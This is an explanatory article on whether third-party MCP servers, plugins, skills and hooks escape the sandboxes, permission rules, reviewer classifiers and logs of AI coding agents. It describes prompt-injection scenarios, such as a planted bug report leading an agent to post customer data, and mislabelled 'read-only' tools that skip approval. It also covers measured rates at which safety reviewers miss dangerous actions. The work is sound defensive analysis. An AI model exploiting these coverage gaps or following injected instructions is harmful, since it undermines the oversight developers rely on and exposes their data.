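# Whether third-party tools and plugins can bypass the shared safety layers of AI agents

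## What is a shared safety layer, and what does it mean to bypass one?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by opening files, running commands, querying a database or posting a message. The agent host is the program that runs the model, keeps its context (the text the model works from) and carries out its tool calls. One example is a coding assistant on a developer's laptop. A component is anything a third party adds to the host, such as a tool server, plugin, skill or hook.

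The developer of the host, or the organisation that deploys it, usually sets up some protections once for the whole product, such as rules about which actions need approval, limits on which files a process can open, a text filter and a log. Each of these is a shared safety layer. It is "shared" because it is meant to apply to every component, including those installed long after the host shipped. Whether it does apply to them all depends on where it is placed in the system.

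### A coding agent and its parts

Suppose a developer at a company that sells subscriptions uses a coding agent on her laptop. The host gives the model a shell, or command line, by running the commands the model writes. The shell is not a component because it came with the host, but she has added four components.

Two of them are MCP servers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools and data, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through this protocol. The AI company Anthropic open-sourced MCP in November 2024, and *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) announced its largest revision so far on July 28, 2026. The developer's database server is local, so it runs on her laptop. Her issue-tracker server is remote and runs on its publisher's machines. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* page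 for its coding agent Codex makes the same distinction. A command starts a local server as a process, while the user reaches a remote one at an address. A local server is therefore an ordinary program, and without further limits it can open whatever the developer's account can open. The remote server's code never runs on the laptop, so the laptop's limits on running programs don't apply to it.

She has also installed a skill, a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. This skill explains how the company changes the structure of its database and includes a script that checks each change. Her setup also includes a hook, a command the host runs automatically at a set point in a session. This hook formats each file after the agent edits it.

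One component can also contain another. According to the same OpenAI page, a Codex plugin can bundle its own MCP servers. The user can switch these servers on or off and set a policy for their tools, but the plugin supplies the command that starts them.

The host creates a separate client for each of the two servers, and each client talks only to its own server. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation, enforces security policy and handles consent, and servers should not be able to "see into" one another. The protocol does not cover the skill or the hook. In this set-up, the skill enters as text in the model's context plus a script that the model runs through the shell, and the hook is a command that the host runs by itself.

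### One database call, from request to effect

A bug report in the issue tracker complains that a customer appears twice. The developer asks the agent to remove the duplicate.

When the session began, the host started the database server and requested a list of its tools. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025) specification, the reply gives each tool's name, a description, a schema for its arguments and, optionally, annotations about its behaviour. The model now reads the bug report, looks up the two records and produces a request to call the database tool with a statement that deletes one row. The request is only text. The host parses it, decides whether to carry it out and, if so, passes it to the client, which sends it to the server. The server connects to the database with its own credentials and executes the statement, deleting the row. The result returns through the client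 to the host, which adds it to the context, and the model reads that the deletion worked.

Five common layers act on this call, at different points.

| Layer | What it is | Where it acts on the database call |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rule | A setting that allows a tool call, denies it or makes the host ask first | After the model's request, before the host passes it on |
| Reviewer model | A second model that judges a proposed action | At the same point |
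| Sandbox | Limits, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, on the files and network a process can reach | While the server's process runs, provided the host started it inside the sandbox |
| Content filter | A check on text for forbidden or suspicious material | On the arguments going out, and on the result before the model reads it |
| Log | A record of calls and results | At the host, when the request leaves and when the result arrives |

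Of the protections in the table, only the sandbox acts on the server while it runs. The others act on messages entering or leaving the host. The permission rule checks the statement the model wrote but can't control what the server then executes. Suppose the server receives a request to delete one row and instead empties the whole database table. The permission rule has already approved the request, and the log will show that request and whatever result the server returned, even if that result is false. The sandbox does not help much here either. It can keep the server away from the developer's source code, but it has to allow the database connection the server needs to work. The database account whose password the server holds determines what the server can do through that connection.

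The protocol does little to close this gap. The tool rules in its November 2025 revision require servers to validate inputs, control access and clean up their outputs. They only recommend that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the inputs, check results before the model reads them, and keep a log. The general part of Model Context Protocol (2025) is stricter about consent, which hosts must obtain before they invoke any tool. But it also acknowledges that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Many of the binding duties therefore fall on the third party, whose conduct is in doubt, and the developer depends on the maker of her host for a confirmation prompt before the deletion.

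### Anderson's reference monitor

Half a century ago, the US Air Force faced a similar problem when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), reporting for an expert panel in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, said the hard case was the "malicious user", someone with legitimate access who writes programs to reach data he isn't cleared to see. The defences of the time kept outsiders out but didn't stop someone who already had access. A third-party component puts the host in much the same position, because it is already inside the system once the developer installs it.

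Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to any program, data or device against a list of authorised kinds of reference. The list can take the form of a matrix, with a row for each program that seeks access and a column for each thing it might reach. In the developer's set-up, the database server's row would hold "read" and "write" under the customer database and nothing under the source code. The hook's row would hold "read" and "write" under the source code and nothing under the network.

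One of the three requirements of this idea is that the mechanism must be tamper-proof. If the host keeps its permission rules in a file that the shell can write to, the model can loosen its own rules, so even well-drafted rules offer little protection.

It must also always be invoked. A permission rule on the model's tool calls does not cover the hook, because the host runs the hook's command without any request from the model. Anderson concluded that if a system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. On this view, a database server that a developer lets run unchecked must meet the same requirements.

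The mechanism must also be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely. Code that compares a tool's name with a list can perhaps meet this standard, but a reviewer model currently cannot, because nobody knows how to verify that a large language model will catch every bad request. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same lack of understanding and concludes that agents need several layers of defence, since no single measure comes with a formal guarantee.

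Anderson's example of a system that failed the test was GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran without that confinement, even when acting for the user. The supervisor could not itself qualify as the monitor because, with its supporting software, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. An agent is in a similar position if its shell runs in a sandbox but it does its database work through a server outside that sandbox.

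Researchers have begun to apply the idea to agents. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a monitor that checks every tool call before it runs and every result before it enters the model's context. The design assumes that the agent touches the outside world only through tool calls. That is true of the request to delete a row, but not of the hook or anything the database server's process does on its own between calls.

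### Complete mediation and least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and two of them recur throughout the debate about agents. One is complete mediation, which requires that every access to every object be checked for authority, including during start-up, fault recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Start-up matters for the database server because its code begins to run when the host launches it, before the model has requested anything. A check that acts only on tool calls therefore comes too late for whatever the program does first.

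Complete mediation also requires reliably identifying the source of each request. In the example, a command that changes a file might come from the model, the skill's script or the hook, and a host that cannot tell these apart cannot apply different rules to them. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, as a coding agent does when the developer clicks "always allow". MCP lets a server change its list of tools during a session, so a tool she approved in the morning may have a different definition by the afternoon. Unless the host detects the change and asks her again, her approval will cover the new version.

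Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job needs. The developer's database server needs an account that can read and change the customer table, but it doesn't need her source code, her issue-tracker password or access to the rest of the internet. Least privilege doesn't stop the server from misbehaving, but it limits the damage. It also makes problems easier to trace, because if only one component can write to the customer table, there is only one to audit when something goes wrong with it.

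Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A violation is a sign of possible trouble, and someone should check that the trouble has been accounted for or is unimportant. This approach seems right for agents, since a host that strictly satisfied every principle might be too cumbersome to use.

### Four things that people call a bypass

When somebody reports that a plugin "bypassed the sandbox", the report may describe any of four quite different situations.

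Sometimes the layer is on and working but never covered the component, which is called a coverage gap. For example, the developer's sandbox limits the commands that the model runs in the shell, but the host starts the database server as a separate process outside the sandbox.

In other cases the layer could have covered the component, but someone exempted it, as when the developer grows tired of approval prompts and sets the database tools to run without asking. Codex, for example, has an approval mode for each server and an override for each tool, according to OpenAI's May 2026 documentation. A default setting can also exempt a component. A component is exempted, rather than in a coverage gap, if any available setting would bring it under the layer.

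A layer can also run as designed but rely on a component's description of itself. For example, the database server could label its deletion tool "read-only", and the host would then skip the confirmation prompt. MCP's term for these labels is "tool annotations". In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers described all annotations as hints. A client must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and a tool without annotations counts as potentially destructive. According to the maintainers, however, most clients treat any server the user has installed as trusted. In those clients, the rule excludes almost no servers.

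Finally, the layer may cover the component but have a flaw. For example, the developer's permission rule might forbid deletions but fail to recognise one form of deletion. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that even systems built with security as a major aim contained such flaws, and that normal use does not reveal them because normal users do not look for improper paths.

Only a flaw is a vulnerability in the usual sense, something a maker can patch. With a coverage gap, an exemption or a misplaced reliance on annotations, the product may be working exactly as documented. The host's maker has to extend the layer to close a coverage gap, an administrator has to remove the setting that allows an exemption, and the host has to stop acting on annotations it cannot verify. Counting all four as "sandbox bypasses" makes it hard to tell whether hosts are badly built or loosely configured.

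### Harm without any bypass

A component can also do damage when every safety layer covers it and works. The usual route is prompt injection, in which the model wrongly follows text in data or tool descriptions as an instruction. Zhang and colleagues compare it to an old weakness of computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory and so can end up running data as a program. The boundary is even less clear for a language model, because its instructions are text and so is nearly everything it reads during a task. The Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledge that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones that an attacker has planted in a web page, an email or a calendar event.

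Suppose a stranger files a bug report containing instructions meant for the agent instead of the developers. The issue-tracker server delivers it, as it should. If the model follows the instructions, it may look up customer records in the database and write them into a comment on the bug, where the stranger can read them. The permission rules allow both database lookups and comments because the developer needs them. The database server stays inside its sandbox, if it has one, and the log shows two ordinary calls. A content filter or a reviewer model might catch the customer data before it is posted, but both sometimes misjudge text.

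The tracker in this story accurately passes on what somebody wrote. A hostile component can be designed to mislead the model, either through its results or through the descriptions of its tools, which the model reads before calling any of them. Chinaei ranks sources of text by how far a monitor should trust them. The operator's instructions come first and the user's second, while tool descriptions come last, below the output of untrusted tools.

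The example is dangerous because of how its parts combine. The software developer Simon Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent the "lethal trifecta". Here, the database supplies the private data, and the issue tracker supplies the other two. The Model Context Protocol maintainers therefore treat risk as a property of the whole session, which no annotation on a single tool can express.

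Blocking a call may not be enough, because, as Chinaei points out, a model can learn something from the denial and pass it on in a later call that the rules permit. In a small test on three constructed attacks, including this one, a simpler monitor that did not follow chains of influence between calls missed all three.

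## Which parts of an agent do sandboxes and permission rules cover today?

Sandboxes in today's coding agents are mostly designed for the shell commands that the model runs. They cover third-party components only partly, and how much they cover varies by product. Permission rules cover more, because a host can check a call to any tool, but they don't restrict what a component does once the call is allowed.

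The table compares five products. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent and Codex is OpenAI's. Visual Studio Code (VS Code) is Microsoft's code editor, which can run agents from several makers. GitHub Copilot has a desktop app and a command-line version (CLI). Docker Sandboxes, from the container company Docker, runs other makers' agents inside a small virtual machine. The dates are those of the makers' documentation. "Optional" means someone has to turn the protection on, and "unclear" marks an open question, not necessarily a gap.

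| Part of the agent | Claude Code (Oct–Nov 2026) | Codex (May 2026) | VS Code (Nov–Dec 2026) | GitHub Copilot (Nov 2026) | Docker Sandboxes (Nov 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | Optional, off by default | Covered by default | Optional | Optional, off by default in the app | Covered |
| Built-in file and web tools | Not covered; permission rules apply | Files covered; web search has its own setting | Unclear | Web requests partly covered; files unclear | Covered |
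| Local MCP servers | Not covered | Unclear, probably not covered | Optional for each server, macOS and Linux only | Covered by default in the CLI once the sandbox is on | Not covered if registered with Docker's gateway |
| Remote MCP servers (the connection) | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
| Hooks | Not covered | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Covered |
| Skill scripts run through the shell | As shell commands | As shell commands | As shell commands | As shell commands | Covered |

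### Shell commands and built-in tools

A shell command is easy to confine because the host starts it and can have the operating system restrict it as soon as it runs. According to Anthropic's description as of 21 October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, and the open-source tool bubblewrap on Linux. Any process the command starts inherits the same limits. The command can write to the working directory and a temporary directory. By default, it can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords. It can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against an initially empty list of allowed domains.

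All of this applies only after someone turns the sandbox on. Codex, by contrast, runs local commands in a sandbox by default and needs approval to go beyond its boundary, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox* as of 26 May 2026. By default, commands can write only in the current workspace and have no network access.

Sandboxes that cover the same parts of an agent can also differ greatly in strictness. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* (23 November 2026) lists outbound connections as allowed by default in both the Copilot app and the CLI. In the CLI, sandboxed commands can also read developer tools' configuration by default, including the access tokens that package managers store in it. A malicious build script could therefore send a token to a stranger's server from inside the CLI's sandbox on default settings. In Codex, the same script would have no network access unless the developer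 agreed to it.

Sandbox protection also depends on the operating system. On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox runs only inside the Linux environment that Windows can host. Codex has a native Windows sandbox, and Copilot's needs a recent release of Windows 11. Two developers using the same agent with the same settings file can therefore have different protection.

Built-in tools run inside the host's own process. When Claude Code uses one to open a file or fetch a web page, permission rules control whether it may, and the sandbox doesn't apply. If the developer from the earlier example wants to hide a file of passwords and lists it only in the sandbox settings, shell commands can't read it but the built-in file tool still can. If she writes only a permission rule that denies reading, the rule stops the file tool and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading files, according to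 Anthropic's documentation of 31 October 2026. It doesn't stop a script that opens the file. To block the script too, she needs the sandbox as well as the deny rule, because Claude Code adds the paths in such rules to the sandbox's limits. Her database server can still read the file even with both in place.

### Local MCP servers

That server is outside both protections because Claude Code starts local MCP servers as ordinary processes with the user's full access. It can open her source code, her login keys and any website, even when the sandbox is on.

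The sandbox can even lead the model to use the unprotected server. If the model queries the database from the sandboxed shell, the query will probably fail. According to Anthropic, most database drivers ignore the proxy, which is the only way out of the sandbox, even to a host that the developer has allowed. If the model calls the MCP server instead, the connection works because the server runs outside the sandbox. GCOS III had much the same weakness.

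The evidence for Codex is thinner. *Update README.md (#2564)*, an undated change preserved in a mirror of the Codex code repository, warned that "trusted" MCP tool calls run outside the sandbox. It called this intentional, since users configure these tools themselves and the tools often need to reach databases, issue trackers and other outside services. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (26 May 2026) defines the sandbox mode as what Codex can technically do when it runs model-generated commands, and it applies the network rules to programs that those commands start. A database server that Codex starts from a settings file doesn't fit that definition. This is consistent with the older warning, so local servers probably still run outside the sandbox, but that isn't certain.

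VS Code lets users choose whether to sandbox each local MCP server. As of 6 November 2026, Microsoft's *MCP configuration reference* describes a setting that does this on macOS and Linux. The user can list the folders the server may write to, the domains it may contact and the files it may not read. There is no list of files it may read, so any file the user doesn't block stays readable. The setting exists only in VS Code's own configuration format, so projects that describe their servers in the portable format, which Copilot sessions read directly, have no such setting for each server.

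Copilot's CLI has the broadest default coverage. Once the user enables the sandbox, local MCP servers run inside it unless someone turns that off, and so do language servers, the helper programs that analyse code for an editor. The developer's database server would then lose access to most of her home directory without further setup. It could still read and write files in her current project, because Copilot gives sandboxed processes access to the working directory by default.

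Docker Sandboxes isolates the agent, but a local MCP server that the agent uses can run directly on the user's machine. According to Docker's *MCP gateway* (26 November 2026), the user registers servers on the host machine, and the agent connects to them from inside its sandbox through a gateway. A local server registered this way runs outside the sandbox and can reach files, network resources and any credentials available to it. Docker warns users to register only commands they trust. In the default mode, the agent can also search the registered servers and attach one during a session, so it can start using a process outside the sandbox without a new decision by the user. A server that the user configures directly in the agent, without the gateway, would presumably start inside the sandbox.

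These differences are partly a matter of product design. When Anthropic released the software behind Claude Code's sandbox, it said the software could confine MCP servers and other processes, but in Claude Code the company applied it to the shell tool. A maker might hesitate to sandbox MCP servers because, as with the database driver, a server that can't reach its database is useless.

### Remote MCP servers

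For the issue-tracker server, which runs on its publisher's machines, a local layer can at most control the connection and what travels over it.

Claude Code's list of allowed domains applies to sandboxed commands but not to MCP connections, so removing the tracker's address from that list would not cut off the tracker. In Copilot's CLI, if MCP sandboxing is on, the setting for local network access also applies to remote MCP connections. This can keep a supposedly remote address from leading back to a service on the developer's own machine, but it does not control what the publisher does with the data it receives.

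As of 10 September 2026, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* distinguishes two kinds of MCP connection in the Agents API, a service companies use to build their own agents. "Executor" connections start from the customer's environment, where the agent's code runs, while remote connections start from OpenAI's service. A firewall around the customer's environment can therefore block executor connections but not remote ones, which don't pass through it. A company that relies on its firewall to control which servers an agent may contact has to know which kind of connection each server uses.

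### Hooks and skill scripts

The developer's formatting hook runs with her full access in Claude Code, as the database server does. Anthropic's October list of processes that run outside the sandbox also includes plugin monitors (background programs that come with a plugin) and the command that fills the status line. A "mod", a kind of plugin that runs its own code inside Claude Code, can also start processes outside the sandbox. A user who thinks of a plugin as a bundle of tools for the model may not expect it to contain any of these.

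Organisations sometimes use hooks as a safety layer, for example to inspect each tool call before it runs. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* (3 December 2026) advises against treating a custom hook as a universal permission check or a complete audit trail, because hooks vary in what they cover and how they behave when they fail. It also says not to assume that a setting for one agent in VS Code protects another, and that the sandbox covers "supported processes, not every tool".

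In Docker Sandboxes, an agent's hooks run inside the virtual machine with the agent. But the environment file that describes how to set up a sandbox can contain commands that run on the user's machine after the sandbox starts. These commands are not agent hooks, but anyone reviewing a project that includes such a file should treat them with the same suspicion.

Skills are harder to classify because one package can act in several ways. When the model runs a skill's script through the shell, the script gets the same protection as other shell commands. A Claude Code skill can also contain an inline command. Anthropic explains that the host runs this command and inserts its output into the skill's text before the model sees any of it. The model therefore never requests the command, and it is unclear whether the sandbox applies. Anyone checking what a skill can do has to look for inline commands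 as well as scripts.

### Permission to call and confinement while running

Permission rules fill some of the gaps in the table. In Claude Code, they apply to MCP tools as well as to the shell and the built-in tools. For each call, Claude Code checks the rules that deny it first, then those that require it to ask the user, then those that allow it. The first match decides, so a narrow allow rule can't override a broad deny rule. A rule can name a single tool or every tool from one server.

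Permission rules are less precise for MCP tools than for shell commands. In Claude Code's settings files, a rule for an MCP tool can't depend on the arguments of the call. If a developer's database server has one tool that accepts any statement, she can allow that tool, deny it or have the host prompt her every time, but she can't write a rule in those files that allows lookups and blocks deletions. To do that, she would have to add a deny rule each time she starts the program or write a hook that reads the statement.

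Codex has a sandbox mode and a separate approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask the user. A user can turn off all approval prompts and keep the sandbox, or do the reverse. The approval policy matters more for MCP tools, given the doubt about the sandbox. According to OpenAI's May documentation, Codex always asks before calling a tool annotated as destructive, even if the tool is also annotated as read-only. This is a sensible way to handle contradictory annotations, but it works only if the database server's author labelled the deletion tool honestly.

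Suppose the label is honest, the host asks and the developer reads the statement carefully before approving it. Her approval covers that one message, but the server's process has been running since the session began. If the server copies her source code to its publisher while it deletes the row, or an hour earlier, no permission rule applies, because the model didn't call a tool to do the copying. Denying all the server's tools would stop the model from using the server, but it wouldn't restrict what the process does.

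Anthropic draws the same distinction for shell commands. Before a command runs, Claude Code uses its text to decide whether to permit it, while the operating system enforces limits on the running process, even if the command does more than its name suggests. A developer can have both protections for shell commands, but for a local MCP server in Claude Code she has only the permission check unless she adds her own boundary.

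A sandbox often replaces the permission prompt. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* (June 2026) explains that in "auto-allow" mode, sandboxed commands run without asking the user because the sandbox contains them. This is reasonable for a build script whose worst effects are on local files. Microsoft's VS Code likewise approves tool calls automatically when the user has sandboxed an MCP server, on the grounds that the server runs in a controlled environment.

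That reasoning fails for the database server, because the sandbox has to leave the connection to the customer records open. Before the developer turned the sandbox on, a prompt might have shown her the deletion. Now the deletion goes ahead without one. The sandbox protects her laptop, but she has lost a check on her database, which may well be more valuable. The setting suits a server that only reads local files much better.

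### One boundary around the whole agent

The alternative is to put the entire host, and everything it starts, inside a boundary. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* (25 November 2026) lists several ways to do this with Claude Code: Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a container, a virtual machine or a session on Anthropic's own servers. All of them also restrict file tools, local MCP servers and hooks. Anthropic says users should always use one of these when they switch off permission prompts altogether, and that the shell sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended work.

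The sandbox runtime, still a research preview, takes the least effort of the options that run on the user's own machine. It uses the same mechanisms as the shell sandbox and blocks the network until the user allows particular domains. The developer's database driver would probably have the same problem there as in the shell. A container may suit her better. Anthropic publishes an example with a firewall that blocks outgoing connections except to approved destinations, and it can let a connection through without special support from the driver.

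An outer boundary separates the agent from the rest of the laptop, but it doesn't separate the components inside it from each other. The source code has to be inside so the agent can edit it, and the database server is inside too. OpenAI gives a similar warning about running Codex in a development container with its own sandbox off, where a malicious project can steal anything available in the container, including Codex's credentials. Anthropic adds that data the agent can read may still leak if the container allows any outgoing traffic. To keep the database server away from the source code, the developer has to give the server its own boundary, which she can do by starting it separately under the same runtime.

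## What can shared filters, reviewers and logs see of a third-party component?

Filters, reviewer models and logs work on messages, so they can cover components outside the sandbox, including remote servers. But they miss anything a component does without sending a message through the host.

### Where a filter can read

In the developer's set-up, her database server first sends text to the host when it lists its tools. A filter could check those tool descriptions before the model reads them, the arguments of each call before they go to the server, and each result when it comes back. It could also check the model's output, which includes both its replies to the developer and its requests for tool calls.

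A host may not use all four. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter (the company calls it a probe) that scans file contents, web pages, shell output and responses from external tools. That list doesn't include tool descriptions, although they also come from third parties and enter the model's context.

None of these points shows the server's internal code or its own network traffic, such as a copy of the customer table being sent to an outsider. With the remote issue tracker, a filter can stop a password from leaving in a call's arguments. But once a bug report reaches the publisher, nothing on the laptop can show whether the publisher deletes it, sells it or trains a model on it.

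### Claude Code's classifier

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's approval prompts with a second model, the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that new sessions on individual and team plans were to start in this mode from 14 August. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) adds that version 2.1.283 made it the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan.

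Suppose the model calls the database tool to delete the duplicate customer. Claude Code applies its permission rules first, and if one of them allows the tool outright, the call runs without going to the classifier. In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every shell command. But as of 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* doesn't list rules for MCP tools among them. So if the developer once clicked "always allow" for the database tool, she has probably exempted it from the classifier too.

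Claude Code automatically approves read-only actions and most file edits inside the working directory. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which receives the user's messages, the agent's earlier tool calls (except lookups such as file reads) and the project's file of standing instructions. Claude Code removes the model's prose so that the agent's justifications can't influence the decision. It also removes all tool results, so hostile text in a bug report, for example, can't reach the classifier directly.

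The classifier doesn't see tool results, so it can't check details the agent learned from them. If the developer wrote "remove the duplicate" and the agent's call deletes the row with a certain customer number, the classifier can't check that the number belongs to the duplicate. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for resistance to prompt injection. The design works better against the planted bug report. There, the agent's call would post customer records in a comment, which the developer never asked for, so the classifier can block it without seeing the bug report.

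The classifier makes up to two passes. The first outputs only a yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second examines the same input with written reasoning and can overrule the first. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

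By September, a hook could also attach a note to a tool result for the classifier to read. The note can restore some of the missing context, but the classifier then relies on whoever wrote the hook.

The classifier's decisions depend heavily on what the user seems to have authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much privilege agent defences leave open, found that auto mode allowed every call presented to it when the user's message contained the instruction to make that call. That may be reasonable for a classifier that stands in for the user. But if a developer pastes a plugin's set-up instructions into the chat, the classifier may treat them as her own. Anthropic says it should still block attempts to send code or secrets to outsiders, whatever the user has asked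 for.

### Codex's automatic review

Codex's reviewer, Auto-review, checks far fewer actions. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, as of 26 May 2026, it reviews only requests that would otherwise wait for a person's approval, including commands that need to leave the sandbox, blocked network requests, file edits outside the permitted folders, and MCP calls that require approval. Actions that are already allowed run without review.

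*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven.

The database deletion reaches this reviewer only if the tool's annotations or approval mode require approval, so a false "read-only" label may keep the call from reaching the reviewer as well as the developer.

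When a request does arrive, a separate Codex agent reads the proposed action and a shortened transcript, and can look up missing facts without changing anything. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, it also reads tool outputs. It could therefore check that the row to be deleted matches the duplicate record, but this also exposes it to hostile text in the bug report. Neither reviewer reads the agent's hidden reasoning.

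The reviewer then weighs the risk against what the user has authorised. OpenAI says that low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed if the policy allows them, while high-risk actions need enough user authorisation and no rule against them. The policy always denies critical-risk actions. If the review breaks down or times out, the action doesn't run. After a denial, Codex tells the agent to find a safer approach and not to pursue the same result by a workaround. The turn ends after three denials in a row, or ten among its last 50 reviews.

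### How often the reviewers are wrong

Most of the published figures come from the two makers. Anthropic tested its classifier on ordinary tool calls by its employees, on real actions that went beyond what a user wanted, and on generated attempts to leak data. It later ran a study with paid testers in which one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. It also had the safety company Apollo Research insert synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding work.

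*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, on besthub.dev, summarises a study by Ji and colleagues. They wrote 128 administration scenarios, such as cancelling jobs or cleaning up branches, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. A Claude model judged the resulting actions, and people verified its judgments.

For Codex, Trębacz and colleagues compared the reviewer's decisions with requests that OpenAI users had approved, and measured its misses on synthetic cases.

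| Test | Cases | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: employees' ordinary calls (Anthropic) | 10,000 | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Claude Code: real actions beyond the user's wishes (Anthropic) | 52 | 17% | Not measured |
| Claude Code: generated data leaks (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Claude Code: one dangerous command per session (Anthropic) | 1,053 | 11% | Not reported |
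| Claude Code: Apollo's synthetic attacks (Anthropic) | Not given | 12%, then 7% after changes | Not reported |
| Claude Code: administration scenarios (besthub.dev) | 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Codex: requests users had approved (Trębacz and colleagues) | Not given | Not measured | 0.9% |
| Codex: synthetic overeager actions (Trębacz and colleagues) | Not given | 9.7% | Not measured |
| Codex: synthetic prompt injections (Trębacz and colleagues) | Not given | 0.7%, or 9.8% with deletions and tampering included | Not measured |

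The 17% figure is based on about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The first pass alone missed 6.6% of these actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second pass was a deliberate tradeoff that reduced false alarms but increased misses.

Ji and colleagues found a rate nearly five times as high partly because their scenarios deliberately included vague requests, where it is hardest to tell what the user has authorised. Another reason is that only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier. The published percentages imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions weren't among those 160. Claude Code had let them through at an earlier step, so a better classifier wouldn't have caught them. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that did reach it.

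Apollo's attacks are closer to what a hostile component might attempt, since Apollo built them to find failures. The drop from 12% to 7% covers attacks that Apollo had shown Anthropic as well as a set it had withheld. On the withheld set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, which suggests that the improvement extends beyond the attacks Anthropic had seen.

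Neither maker gives a separate rate for calls to third-party tools. The closest evidence is from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests what happens when the harm lies in code the reviewer can't read. In 102 tasks, the user asks the agent to run a project tool, for example to deploy a website, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task is paired with another that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

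With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no approval check. Wu and colleagues ran the real Claude Code program and its rules, but with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the classifier, so these figures don't quite describe Anthropic's product as shipped.

Wu and colleagues' own reviewer worked better when it had information about what a command did. When it saw the full conversation without that information, harm fell to 17.6%, but the reviewer was so strict that it also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Adding a report of the command's effects during a trial run in an isolated copy of the project reduced harm to 7.8% and the share of harmless twins blocked to 1.0%.

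An honest third-party database server and a malicious one can also receive identical requests to delete one row, so a reviewer that reads only the request has no basis for approving one and blocking the other. Wu and colleagues' trial run covers only shell commands, so it wouldn't help with the remote tracker.

### Filters that screen tool results

The probe in Claude Code checks tool results. If a result looks like an attempt to redirect the model, the probe adds a warning to the context, with instructions to treat the content as suspect and return to what the user asked for. The suspicious text still reaches the model, so even when the probe is correct, the outcome depends partly on the model's judgement.

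Neither of Anthropic's two accounts of auto mode gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for the probe. The closest measurement covers the whole system, including the model's own resistance to injection. Anthropic commissioned it from the company Trajectory Labs, which ran it in July 2026 on 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, with ten attempts at each. The attacks aimed at outcomes such as data theft or financial fraud, and the agents used a browser through MCP tools that Trajectory Labs had written.

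Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, which could change the 5.83% figure.

These results are very limited evidence about the filter. With auto mode's safeguards off, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so there was almost nothing left for the probe and the classifier to catch. The Codex figures are more informative about a shared layer, because success fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review. But the sandbox also changed between those two settings, so the drop can't be attributed to the reviewer alone.

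The attacker couldn't adapt either. The attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, a model outside the test, so nobody had tuned them to the probe or to either reviewer. Someone writing a hostile component could do that tuning by installing the same agent and rewriting a tool's output until it got through. A zero success rate for a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence about a determined attacker. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zhan and colleagues titled *Adaptive attacks break defenses against indirect prompt injection attacks on LLM agents*. OpenAI's red team, whose job is to attack the company's systems, found cases in which Auto-review could be misled into approving commands.

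### Tools leave a record, skills leave less

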